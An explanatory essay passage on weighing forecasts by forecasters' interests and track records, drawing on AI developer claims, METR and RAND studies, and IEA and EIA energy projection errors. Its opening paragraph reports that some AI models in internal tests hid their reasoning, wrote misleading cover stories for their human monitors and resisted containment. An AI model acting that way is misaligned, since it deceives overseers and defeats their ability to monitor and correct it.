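Staff see the work more closely than executives do, though they see less of the company as a whole. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who described internal debates about whether anyone can safely release the strongest models. In internal tests, those models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the humans monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Some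 insiders believe the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models.

These risk forecasts come from people whose income depends on the product, and they contradict what a salesperson would want the public to hear. But staff who talk to a reporter are not a random sample of their colleagues, and "many employees" could mean a fifth of a safety team or half of the company. Anonymity protects them from being fired, but it also protects anyone who exaggerates. Their account is more credible where it overlaps with statements from executives, who have different reasons to speak. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

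Former staff, such as Jacob Coxon after he left Anthropic, no longer have a job at the company to protect. But some still own shares, and some have grievances or new careers criticising the industry. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. A researcher who left OpenAI in January 2026 would have known only the slow decline in loss, and could have given a sincere, well-informed forecast that was obsolete within weeks.

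The reliability of company documents depends on why they were written. OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019, long before it planned to show the figures to anyone, so it had good reason to measure accurately. Companies face legal penalties if they mislead investors in the documents for a share sale. Anthropic stated in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Its safety policy defines this as capabilities improving, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra compared the same policy with METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

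In this case the company was more cautious than the outsider, which counts against the assumption that developers always exaggerate. But not every warning in a filing is a good forecast, because lawyers have reason to list too many. Shareholders can sue over a danger that the company failed to mention, but rarely over one that it mentioned and that never arrived.

### The cost of ignoring insiders

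A policymaker who discounts developers' forecasts has to rely on other forecasters, and those with nothing to sell can be wrong for years, as public energy agencies were about solar power. An example from AI is METR's estimate of how quickly models improve. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes about half the time. It first estimated that time horizons double every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that several models reached the predicted lengths one to three months early. *METR Time Horizons* later reported a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models.

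Over two years, a doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by about 11, while a doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by about 116. METR had warned from the start that the pace might be increasing, but only six data points supported the faster estimate, and a cautious planner would have used the slower one. Relying on a neutral source can therefore do as much harm as relying on an interested one, though this doesn't prove that developers' forecasts were better over the same period.

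Discounting a developer's forecast is a bet, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on defences that would save $4 billion if AI systems reach some dangerous ability within two years. The spending pays for itself if the chance is above 25%. A developer puts the chance at 40%, but an official who suspects salesmanship halves it to 20% and does nothing. If the developer was right, doing nothing has an expected cost of $1.6 billion, $600 million more than the defences. If the official was right, buying the defences would have meant an expected loss of only $200 million, because they cost $1 billion and would have saved $800 million on average.

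The government has good reason to heed the developer's forecast here because preparation is cheap compared with the harm. If the defences instead cost $3 billion, the government would need to think the danger at least 75% likely to justify them, so the developer's 40% forecast would not be enough even if taken at face value.

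## The case for weighting forecasts by their record and their checkability

The official in that example halved the developer's 40% because the developer had something to sell. Others would first ask where the 40% came from. The developer might have run tests that outsiders can repeat, or asked a few engineers for their impressions. It might also have issued ten such figures before, most of them too high. On this third view, an official should find out how a forecast was made and checked before considering who made it, though the forecaster's interest still matters.

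One reason is that honest people with first-hand experience can be badly wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which METR timed experienced programmers with and without the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers were 19% slower with the tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. They had no product to sell, so examining their motives would not have exposed the error. Today's tools are far stronger, and the 19% figure is out of date, but Anthropic's staff were also reporting an impression when they estimated their own speedup at about twelve times.

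Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the paper's text. The researchers found citations of papers that didn't exist and claims that the models had stated too confidently, and each coauthor then checked every reference in the manuscript. These checks give readers a reason not to judge the paper by its source alone.

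### How far one forecast should move a reader

An invented example shows how to put numbers on a forecaster's interest and reliability. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems will gain some dangerous ability by the end of 2028. A developer then announces that the ability is coming soon. The official judges that the developer would say "soon" 90% of the time if that were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because the developer benefits from excitement.

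Out of 100 such situations, the ability arrives in 20. The developer says "soon" in 18 of those and in 48 of the other 80. The official hears "soon" 66 times, and it is true 18 times, or 27%. An insider with the same knowledge and nothing to gain might also say "soon" in 18 of the 20, but in only 16 of the other 80. Hearing it from that person should raise the official's estimate to 18 out of 34, or 53%.

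The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two rates. For the developer, that ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 4, or 27% again.

The developer's silence is much more informative than its announcement because the developer has an incentive to promise a breakthrough. The developer doesn't say "soon" in 2 of the true cases and 32 of the false ones, so an official who doesn't hear the word should lower the estimate from 20% to about 6%.

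Checking can improve the developer's ratio without changing its interests. Suppose outsiders will repeat the developer's tests before the official decides, and the prospect of embarrassment halves its rate of false announcements, from 60% to 30%. The ratio then rises to 3, and the official's estimate rises to 43%.

| Who says "soon" | How often, if true | How often, if false | Ratio | Official's estimate afterwards |
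|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, unchecked | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Developer, checked | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Disinterested insider | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 53% |

Whether these differences matter depends on the decision. If preparing costs 1 and averts a loss of 5, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 20%. All three estimates are above that, so the official should prepare and needn't settle how honest the developer is. If preparing costs 2, the threshold rises to 40%. The developer's unchecked forecast no longer justifies preparing, but the insider's does, and so does the developer's once outsiders have repeated the tests. An official can work out the threshold first and pay for checking only if the plausible estimates fall on both sides of it.

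The official's starting point matters as much as the discount. An official who began at 5% would reach only 7% after hearing the developer and 19% after hearing the insider, and would not prepare in either case, even at the lower threshold. In debates over AI policy, people who argue about the developer's motives may actually disagree about the starting point.

### What counts as a check

The 60% and the 30% in the table are guesses, and an official needs some way to replace them with evidence. Published test scores help less than they seem to. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. In another case, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a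 public leaderboard and released a substantially different version. Neither episode proves that a score was false, but an outsider who saw only the number could not know what it measured.

Sarma and colleagues want testers to keep some questions secret and to write new ones continually, because old questions may be in a model's training data. They also think the institutions that check forecasts should be independent of the organisations whose futures are at stake. So the third view moves the question of interest from the person making the forecast to the person checking it. A government has more choice there, since it can't pick who builds the most advanced models but can pick who tests them.

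### Planning with forecasts

Most AGI forecasts give a date, and Sarma and colleagues consider the dates the least reliable part. They have more confidence in trends in computing power and investment, and in the general shift of forecasts towards earlier years. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, as defence planners do. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible and would do great damage, especially ones that nobody has prepared for.

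Sarma and colleagues also recommend linking forecasts to choices. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance knows little about what to do, because the forecast leaves out whether any action would change that chance. A conditional forecast, which estimates the chance under each policy, is more useful. In an invented example, a forecaster might put the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on hospitals at 20% if the government does nothing, 8% if it pays to update the hospitals' software, and 19% if it only publishes guidance. The official can then compare the two policies. But the forecaster can slant the comparison, and a developer may have strong views about which policy ought to look effective.

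Plans should also include signs that would prompt a rethink. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such signs, which are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and systems that automate more than half of AI research. They don't want either sign to trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these. For dangerous abilities, they would have governments act on the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for workers can wait for measurable job losses, provided governments set up the programmes beforehand.

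This approach lets officials act without settling who is right about AGI, and it favours spending that is useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test models. It is weaker as a guide to how much to spend. Two scenarios can both be plausible and terrible, and a government that can prepare for only one needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely. Preparation can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that premature rules can discourage research, and that nobody can count the research that never happens. They also concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

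### Putting past errors around a new figure

A planner can use a forecaster's long record to put a range around the next forecast. Forecaster A in the invented solar example had errors of +10%, −20%, +10%, +20% and −20%. The standard deviation of those errors, a measure of their typical size, is about 17%. If A now projects 100 gigawatts, the outcome will be about 86 gigawatts if the forecast is 17% too high and about 120 if it is 17% too low. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that A is no better or worse than before, the outcome should fall within that range about two times in three. Five errors are too few for much confidence in the range, but the same method works with a longer record.

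Statisticians call this an empirical prediction interval. Hurricane forecasters use the same idea to draw the cone around a storm's expected track. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested it on 18 quantities in the EIA's Annual Energy Outlook, including oil prices and electricity sales. They built ranges from the spread of errors in the years to 2002 and checked them against the editions of 2003 to 2014. Their score rewarded ranges for being narrow as well as for containing the outcome, so a forecaster couldn't score well just by giving a very wide range.

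Ranges based on past forecast errors did better than the EIA's scenarios for almost every quantity. On average, only 14% of actual values fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. The EIA doesn't present its scenarios as a likely range, but a planner who read them that way would usually have been wrong.

Kaack and colleagues also tried correcting the EIA's projections for bias. If past projections had typically been 5% too high, for instance, they lowered the new one to match. This made the projections worse for most quantities, with coal production and household energy use the only clear exceptions. The direction of the EIA's errors hadn't been steady enough for the correction to work. It seems the obvious remedy for a forecaster like B, whose errors all fell on one side.

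That result weakens the case for subtracting a fixed amount from a developer's forecast, or for raising a cautious one. The EIA's past record was a good guide to the likely size of its errors but a poor guide to their direction. Developers may be different. A company that always profits from optimism has a steady reason to err upwards, which a statistical agency lacks, so its bias might last long enough to correct. Someone would have to show that from the company's own forecasts, though. Until then, widening the forecast's range is safer than moving its centre.

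Error ranges based on past forecasts are reliable only if the future is about as surprising as the past. In 2023 the EIA drew two cones around its projection of carbon dioxide emissions from energy, one to hold 50% of its historical errors and the other 95%. Hennick (2025), in *The role of modeling in the energy transition*, reports a talk by Joseph DeCarolis, then the head of the agency, who thought the exercise useful but asked, "who's to say that those historical projection errors apply to the future?" Shale drilling, wind power and solar power had all grown faster than the modellers expected. Kaack and colleagues give the same caution about their own results, which are based on only about thirty years of outlooks and may not hold for later ones.

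A recent example of the problem comes from AI. A careful analyst could have measured how far METR's time horizons deviated from their early trend and set a forecast range accordingly. That range would have been too narrow once the horizons began to double about twice as fast.

### Experts against formulas

Records also make it possible to compare kinds of forecaster. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared specialists with simple statistical models on six energy technologies. Researchers had asked the specialists for a range of future costs. The models extrapolated past costs, either over time or, following Wright's law, as production accumulates. The team made the models forecast from various past years, using only what was known then, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

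The models were more accurate than the experts. Their ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often, and according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, their central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts were also more confident, generally giving narrower ranges than the models when Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies.

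For five of the six technologies, costs nevertheless fell faster than the central estimates of both experts and models. Wind power specialists also underestimated how fast costs would fall. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) compared surveys of them from 2015 and 2020. Costs had fallen so much faster than predicted that the second group expected costs in 2050 to be half what the first had forecast.

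For AI policy, this comparison counts against assuming that inside knowledge of a technology is enough to forecast it well. It doesn't refute the case for listening to AI developers, who have test results that nobody else has seen, whereas the energy models could use published costs. It also covers only six related technologies over at most ten years, and the team warns against concluding that models beat experts in general. A sensible official would ask a developer why its forecast differs from a simple extrapolation of public trends, and would give the forecast more weight if others could check part of the answer.

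### Short records and rare harms

This method is harder to use for AI than for oil prices, because new technologies have short records and some of the worst harms may never happen often enough for anyone to score the forecasts.

A new energy technology doesn't have the long record that would show which cost model to prefer. *The structure of technological learning*, which deals with equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible models gave materially different cost projections even when they assumed the same rate of learning. The costs of older technologies can also depart from past trends. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021) reviewed forecasting methods in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* and found that forecasters had expected too much cost reduction from nuclear power and too little from offshore wind. This is partly why researchers consult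 experts, who may foresee a breakthrough that past trends don't show.

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, which is a worse problem than a short record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 old predictions about AI in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from predictions that had already failed.

A partial answer is to ask smaller questions. Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a fixed rule for deciding each one. These can reveal a forecaster's habits quickly. Suppose a developer said "soon" about three of five milestones that failed to arrive on time. A forecaster who says "soon" about 60% of such milestones would make at least three errors in five 68% of the time, while one who says it about 20% would do so only 6% of the time. Five results are enough to tell the two apart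 fairly well if the milestones are independent. In AI they often aren't, since one better training method can bring several forward together.

In an experiment from 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how well AI systems would do on standard tests. Both AI researchers and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, guessed too low. The superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margins and were still too low in the second year, by which time the AI researchers had improved. A government that had chosen forecasters by their general record would have relied on the less accurate group.

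Planners can also judge a forecasting method by testing it on older technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on data from 62 technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* recommends asking experts how complex a design is and how much each customer needs it altered, which they judge reliably, and then estimating the likely fall in cost from how similar technologies have fared. The same study reports that researchers checked this approach against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, and that 83% to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. Those costs were already known when they ran the check, so it is a weaker test than a real forecast. The equivalent for AI would be to ask developers how many experiments their AI agents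 run, or what share of the code those agents write, and to have others forecast the date of AGI.

A good short-range record doesn't guarantee skill at longer range. Someone who predicts next year's test scores well may be poor at predicting the 2030s, and Sarma and colleagues describe weighting long-range forecasts by short-range accuracy as an unsolved problem.

Forecasts of rare harms are even harder to judge by their record. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. The first would expect ten years without a catastrophe with 99% probability, and the second with 90%. If ten years pass without one, an official who began by thinking the forecasters equally credible should now favour the first by only 52 to 48. If a year's precautions cost 1 and avert a loss of 200, they are worth taking when the annual chance of catastrophe is above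 0.5%. The second forecast therefore justifies the precautions and the first does not, but a decade of evidence has hardly helped the official choose between them.

Outsiders can test the steps that lead to the harm. If a company warns that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, outsiders can measure whether amateurs who use the model do better on safe versions of the laboratory work than amateurs with only a search engine, and compare the result with the company's prediction. How many people would attempt an attack remains a matter of judgement, and experts don't easily agree on such questions. In a tournament that Sarma and colleagues describe, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate.

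## Why official energy projections missed solar power and shale

Energy supply forecasts can be checked against actual figures every year, whereas forecasts of rare disasters may never be tested. The IEA and the EIA sell neither oil nor solar panels, yet both underestimated solar power for a decade or more. Some critics blame the influence of the fossil fuel industry. If they are right, governments should allow for industry bias even in a public agency's figures. If they are wrong, even neutral forecasters can make large errors that all point the same way.

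If bias explains the errors, agencies that favoured fossil fuels should have forecast too little solar power and too much coal, oil and gas. Forecasters who wanted solar power to succeed should have made the opposite mistakes.

### A new starting point every year

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew the best-known chart of the IEA's errors. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017), he plotted projections of yearly solar installations from 13 editions of the World Energy Outlook, spanning 16 years, against the actual figures. Actual installations climb steeply, while each projection starts from the actual level at the time and then stays almost flat or declines.

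In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey examined why the solar projections were too low in the 2017 and 2018 editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*. The central scenario assumed that governments would renew their policies when they expired. In the 2017 edition, it had almost twice as many installations in 2040 as the Current Policies Scenario, and a scenario with stronger climate policies had about twice as many again. Koomey concluded that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar power, and perhaps the only one. On that logic, installations stop growing when governments stop strengthening their policies.

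Koomey found projections of flat annual solar additions hard to reconcile with falling panel costs. Each doubling of total production had historically cut the cost by 20–25%. If the world has 500 GW of panels and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years, the total reaches 2,500 GW, a little over two doublings, and the cost falls by 40–50%. It would be strange if annual purchases did not grow as the price fell by roughly half.

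The next table compares several IEA figures with outcomes. The earliest figure comes from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article in Unearthed, Greenpeace's news outlet. The 2016 figure comes from Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed?*, and the 2018 figure from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*. The forecasts for 2022–2026 come from Gabbatiss (2022), *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. The 2025 outcomes are the IEA's own counts.

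| IEA publication | Quantity | Projected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Energy Outlook, 2002–2010 editions | Solar installed in 2015 | 1–5 GW | 50 GW |
| Renewable energy report, 2016 | All renewables added in 2018 | 131 GW | About 193 GW in 2019 |
| World Energy Outlook 2018, central scenario | Solar installed in 2035 | 90 GW | 605 GW already in 2025 |
| Renewable energy report, 2020 | All renewables added in 2022–2026 | 1,092 GW | About 1,490 GW in 2024 and 2025 alone |
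| Renewable energy report, 2021 | All renewables added in 2022–2026 | 1,496 GW | About 1,490 GW in 2024 and 2025 alone |

The signed errors for 2015 range from −90% to −98%. Greenpeace campaigns for solar power, but the later rows come from other sources and show errors in the same direction.

The IEA's renewable energy reports contain forecasts, so its usual defence that its scenarios aren't forecasts doesn't apply to them. These forecasts were also too low. After a record 153 GW of new renewable capacity in 2015, the IEA forecast in its 2016 report that yearly additions would fall for three years. By 2020 they had reached 280 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'*.

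Some of the agency's later errors are easier to excuse. In 2022 it raised its forecast for 2022–2026 by another 424 GW, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had made fossil fuels expensive and prompted new policies in Europe and elsewhere. Nobody could expect the earlier reports to allow for a war, but the forecast had already risen by 37% between the 2020 and 2021 reports, before the invasion. The world then added about 690 GW of renewable capacity in 2024 and 800 GW in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). That was nearly as much in two years as the 2021 report had forecast for all five.

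### Right about demand

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland checked the IEA's World Energy Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in pv magazine. They found that projections of total world energy demand had largely come true, while those of wind and especially solar power were far too low. Even the 2022 edition's climate scenario, Net Zero Emissions by 2050, had annual solar installations peaking at 657 GW in 2040. The world installed about 593 GW in 2024, roughly 90% of that peak.

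In *Hits and Misses*, Roger Pielke examined the same data and found errors in more than one direction. The 2006 to 2008 editions projected a massive increase in coal power, but the IEA had cut that projection substantially by 2010. The scenarios that start from a climate target had nuclear power growing quickly, and actual nuclear power has fallen short of every one of them since 2010. Those scenarios also had total energy demand levelling off from about 2020, but it kept rising.

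Sven Teske of the University of Technology Sydney reviewed the IEA's outlooks from 2000 to 2020 and found the agency too optimistic about fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture, and too pessimistic about renewable energy. It left out some sources, such as offshore wind, until they already supplied a significant amount of electricity. Teske sees this record as evidence of a consistent preference for scenarios that disrupt the fossil fuel industry as little as possible.

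The pattern exists, but it is hard to infer the forecasters' motives from it. A forecaster who wants to protect today's industries will project plenty of coal and little solar power, but so will one who assumes that the next decade will resemble the last. The nuclear errors are weaker evidence than they look, because a scenario built around a climate target describes what countries would need to build to meet it, and they may not have built it. Telling the two explanations apart requires a case in which the new energy source was a fossil fuel.

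### The shale surprise

American drillers learned to bore sideways through shale rock and crack it open with high-pressure fluid. Gas production took off around 2008, and oil followed in the early 2010s. In its March 2026 retrospective, the EIA reported that gas production had grown faster than projected in nearly all its cases. In some years it exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case, in which modellers assume more abundant resources and faster progress in drilling. Oil production generally fell between the high and low supply cases, but it rose faster than projected even in the high case. The EIA expected the United States to keep importing far more petroleum than it did, and the country became a net exporter.

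The table compares the EIA's projections with what happened, mostly using its central case.

| American energy | EIA projections compared with outcome | What a slant towards fossil fuels would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar power | Too low | Too low |
| Coal production and use | Too high | Too high |
| Total energy use | Too high | Too high |
| Gas production | Too low | Too high |
| Oil production | Too low | Too high |
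| Nuclear power | Fairly close | Unclear |
| Electricity prices | Close or slightly high | Unclear |
| Gas and coal prices | Too high | Unclear |

The EIA's low projections for oil and gas are hard to reconcile with the claim that it served the industry. A critic could answer that a forecast of scarcity helps drillers ask for access to more land, but by that reasoning any projection, high or low, would support the claim.

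The coal row is also weaker evidence of a slant than it appears. Cheap shale gas pushed coal out of power stations, so even an unbiased forecaster who missed the shale boom would have overestimated coal. Later environmental rules closed more coal plants. Overestimating gas prices should have raised the projections for wind and solar power, because expensive gas makes both look better when modellers choose the cheapest mix of power plants, but those projections were still too low.

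A tendency to expect the recent past to continue explains more of the table. Shale, wind and solar power started small and became cheap quickly, and the EIA underestimated all of them. Nuclear power had no comparable breakthrough, and the EIA's figures for it were fairly close. The error in total energy use also has other causes. The 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic both reduced energy use, and no one could have included either in a 2005 projection.

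### Wright's law and the limits modellers put on it

University researchers made the same mistake about solar power. Many use integrated assessment models, which are computer models of energy, the economy and the climate that calculate the cheapest way to meet a goal such as limiting warming. The IPCC relies on the results. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

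At the average projected decline of 2.6% a year, a system that cost $1,000 in 2010 would have cost about $770 in 2020, since 0.974 to the tenth power is 0.77. At 6% a year, it would have cost about $540. At the actual rate, it cost about $200, so a planner who relied on the average projection would have budgeted almost four times the actual cost.

Most modellers knew that solar power would get cheaper with use, and many built this into their models through Wright's law. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed in the 1930s that the labour needed to build a plane fell by a steady percentage each time total production doubled. In general form:

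cost = starting cost × (total production / starting production)^(−b)

The exponent *b* measures how quickly producers learn. For solar modules, each doubling has cut the cost by around 23%, so *b* is about 0.38 (2^(−0.38) ≈ 0.77). The 23% figure comes from *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017), which summarises a study by climate economists of past solar projections.

Under Wright's law, a forecast that underestimates growth also overestimates future cost. Creutzig found that the IEA had predicted growth of 16–32% a year in solar capacity between 1998 and 2010, while actual growth averaged 38%. At 19% a year, capacity multiplies by 5.7 in ten years, which is 2.5 doublings, and the cost falls to 52% of its starting level. At 38% a year, capacity multiplies by 25, or 4.6 doublings, and the cost falls to 30%. A forecaster who expects slow growth will therefore expect panels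 to stay expensive, which in turn supports the forecast of slow growth.

Modellers who use Wright's law usually add limits to it. Many integrated assessment models assume perfect knowledge of future costs. The cheapest plan may then be to build an enormous number of panels at once, because that makes all later panels cheap. No country could build factories or power lines that fast, so modellers cap the yearly growth of solar power. Many also set a floor cost, below which they assume the price can never fall.

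If a modeller starts with solar systems at $2,000 per kilowatt and sets a cost floor of $1,000, modelled costs reach the floor after fewer than three doublings of cumulative capacity. After that, building more solar power brings no further savings in the model, and some other source may look cheaper. Actual systems cost roughly $500 per kilowatt by 2023. Way and colleagues found that solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the floors in published models, and they know of no evidence that such floors exist.

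Caps and floors can only make solar power's projected growth slower or its projected costs higher. Each may have seemed prudent to the team that chose it, since nobody knows how fast a new industry can expand. But they all push the projection the same way, so even a modeller with no stake in coal will produce a one-sided error. The EIA's model had similar limits. Koomey recalls that an earlier study he worked on found that three layers of arbitrary limits in the 1999 version held back wind power even when the researchers assumed high carbon taxes.

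Way and colleagues recommend dropping the cost floors and attaching error ranges to forecasts based on Wright's law. Researchers had already tested this method on 50 technologies, using only the data available at each date to make roughly 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. A simpler forecast based on Wright's law, published in 2010, came much closer to solar costs in 2020 than any of the IEA's or the academic teams' projections.

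The method's cost forecasts depend on how much the world builds, which limits their use to planners. When Way and colleagues tested the method on solar power, wind power and batteries, they used the actual growth in production for the years being forecast. A planner in 2010 would have needed a good guess about that growth. Wright's law is also useful only for technologies that improve steadily, and most don't. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and nuclear power has become more expensive. For mature fuels, projections by the IEA and academic teams have a better record.

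### The argument over expiring subsidies

The economist Paul Krugman suspected that fossil fuel interests had captured energy experts in ways "both crude and subtle". Michael Levi gave a different explanation in *Why We Fail to Correctly Project Renewable Energy Growth*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He argued that the EIA and the IEA had to project what would happen if policy stayed the same, and renewable energy grew because policy changed. American developers built almost no wind farms in years when the federal tax credit for wind lapsed, and the agencies' modellers had assumed that it would lapse permanently.

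The EIA's wind projections for 2014 support Levi's point. In December 2008 the agency projected that the United States would have 44 GW of large-scale wind power by 2014. Two months later Congress passed an economic stimulus law that extended the wind credit for four years. The agency redid its projection in April 2009 and got 66 GW, according to its reply to critics (EIA 2016). The actual figure for 2014 was 66 GW. The same forecasters, using nearly the same information, cut their error from −33% to almost zero after the law changed.

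The EIA chose this example, and it is a single striking case. The assumed expiry of tax credits also explains the errors for wind better than those for solar power. The 30% solar credit wasn't due to expire until the end of 2016, so an assumed expiry can't account for errors in earlier years. The EIA admitted in the same article that, like many others, it hadn't anticipated the sharp fall in solar costs.

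Levi's defence works less well for the IEA. Its central scenario in 2017 and 2018 assumed that governments would renew expiring policies, but still projected no growth in yearly solar installations. Koomey also pointed out that if policy alone had produced a decade of rapid growth, keeping the same policies should have produced more of it.

Alexander Gilbert and Sovacool (2016), in *Looking the wrong way*, tested several explanations at once. They examined twelve years of EIA projections for six kinds of renewable energy and found that most were consistently too low beyond the short term. They then evaluated five possible causes:

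- The model represented state mandates badly. Many American states oblige utilities to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources.
- The projections let federal tax credits expire.
- The structure of the model had flaws.
- The modellers made an assumption about co-firing, in which a coal plant burns some wood or crop waste along with its coal.
- The EIA's estimates of what it costs to build renewable plants were off.

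Levi attributes the errors to the tax credits, and the current-law rule excuses those errors. It doesn't excuse errors in modelling the state mandates, which were already law, so the projections should have included their full effect. Gilbert and Sovacool thought that modelling the mandates properly was perhaps the most important fix. The model could also project too few wind farms if it lets utilities meet a mandate by co-firing, which means burning wood in existing coal plants. Because electricity supply has to match demand, something else has to fill the gap if the model has too little wind power. Gilbert and Sovacool concluded that the EIA's projections for the whole electricity sector could not be reliable until it fixed the ones for renewables.

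In *Wind and Solar Data Projections from the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2016), the EIA reported that critics also accused it of using outdated costs and undercounting rooftop panels. Its monthly electricity report had covered only solar plants of at least one megawatt until November 2015, when it added smaller ones. The EIA expected to make significant changes to the wind and solar costs in its next outlook, but maintained that its record "does not offer much support" for the charge of consistent underestimation. Ten years later, in its retrospective, it acknowledged that wind and solar power had grown faster than projected since the 2010s. Among the reasons, it listed falling costs, renewed tax credits and state mandates, which cover three of Gilbert and Sovacool's five causes. The current-law rule explains a good part of the error for American wind power, while most of the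 solar error comes from costs.

### Solar power's supporters were too low as well

Greenpeace has no reason to favor coal, and it published some of the most optimistic solar scenarios of their time. According to Creutzig, its scenarios from 2007 to 2010 started with high growth that slowed to 24–32% a year, and actual growth was faster still. Capacity that grows by 28% a year, the middle of Greenpeace's range, multiplies by about 12 in ten years, compared with 5.7 at 19% and 25 at 38%. On this rough comparison, a forecaster's sympathies might explain the difference between 5.7 and 12, but not the difference between 12 and 25.

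The same thing happened in wind power. Levi noted that the European Wind Energy Association, the industry's own lobby, predicted in 2000 that Europe would have 50 GW of wind power by 2010, and raised the figure to 75 GW two years later. Europe had 84 GW by 2012. That is two years after the forecast date, so the revised prediction may have been fairly good, but the first was clearly too low.

Government specialists in renewable energy also underestimated solar power. In 2015 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimated that electricity from large solar plants would cost $91 per megawatt-hour in 2050. By 2024 it had lowered that estimate to $21, according to a review of 40 cost studies described in pv magazine. The magazine also reports that forecasts issued early each year by BloombergNEF, a clean energy research company, have fallen short of actual installations by about 10% on average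 since 2011. That error is much smaller than the IEA's, but BloombergNEF's forecasts look less than a year ahead.

A forecaster's position on fossil fuels therefore somewhat predicts the size of the solar error, but hardly predicts its direction. Hoekstra blames experts' caution, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*. The pv magazine article suggests that even forecasters inside the solar industry want to appear measured and mature. That is a kind of self-interest, since anyone who predicted 38% growth every year for a decade would have risked ridicule. But it is unrelated to selling energy, and neutral forecasters share it. The superforecasters who underestimated AI test scores in Steinhardt's experiment also had nothing to sell.

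Oil companies, which do sell energy, offer a more direct test of commercial interest than public agencies can.

### How recent projections are doing

Solar forecasts for 2026 have so far been too high. BloombergNEF predicted in December 2025 that the world would install 649 GW of solar panels in 2026. It kept that figure in August, then lowered it to 584 GW in October and 556 GW on November 30, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). If the latest figure holds, the December forecast was 17% too high overall and 40% too high for China. BloombergNEF's analysts wrote that 2026 is the year when forecasts "turn out to have been too optimistic", after most of their profession had seriously underestimated solar for nearly two decades.

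The main cause was a change in Chinese policy. In June 2025 China stopped paying wind and solar developers a fixed price and made them compete in auctions and sell on the open market. Solar plants all produce most at midday, so the midday price has collapsed in provinces with many panels. BloombergNEF made its December forecast six months after the rules changed, so its analysts knew about the new policy but misjudged how people would respond to it.

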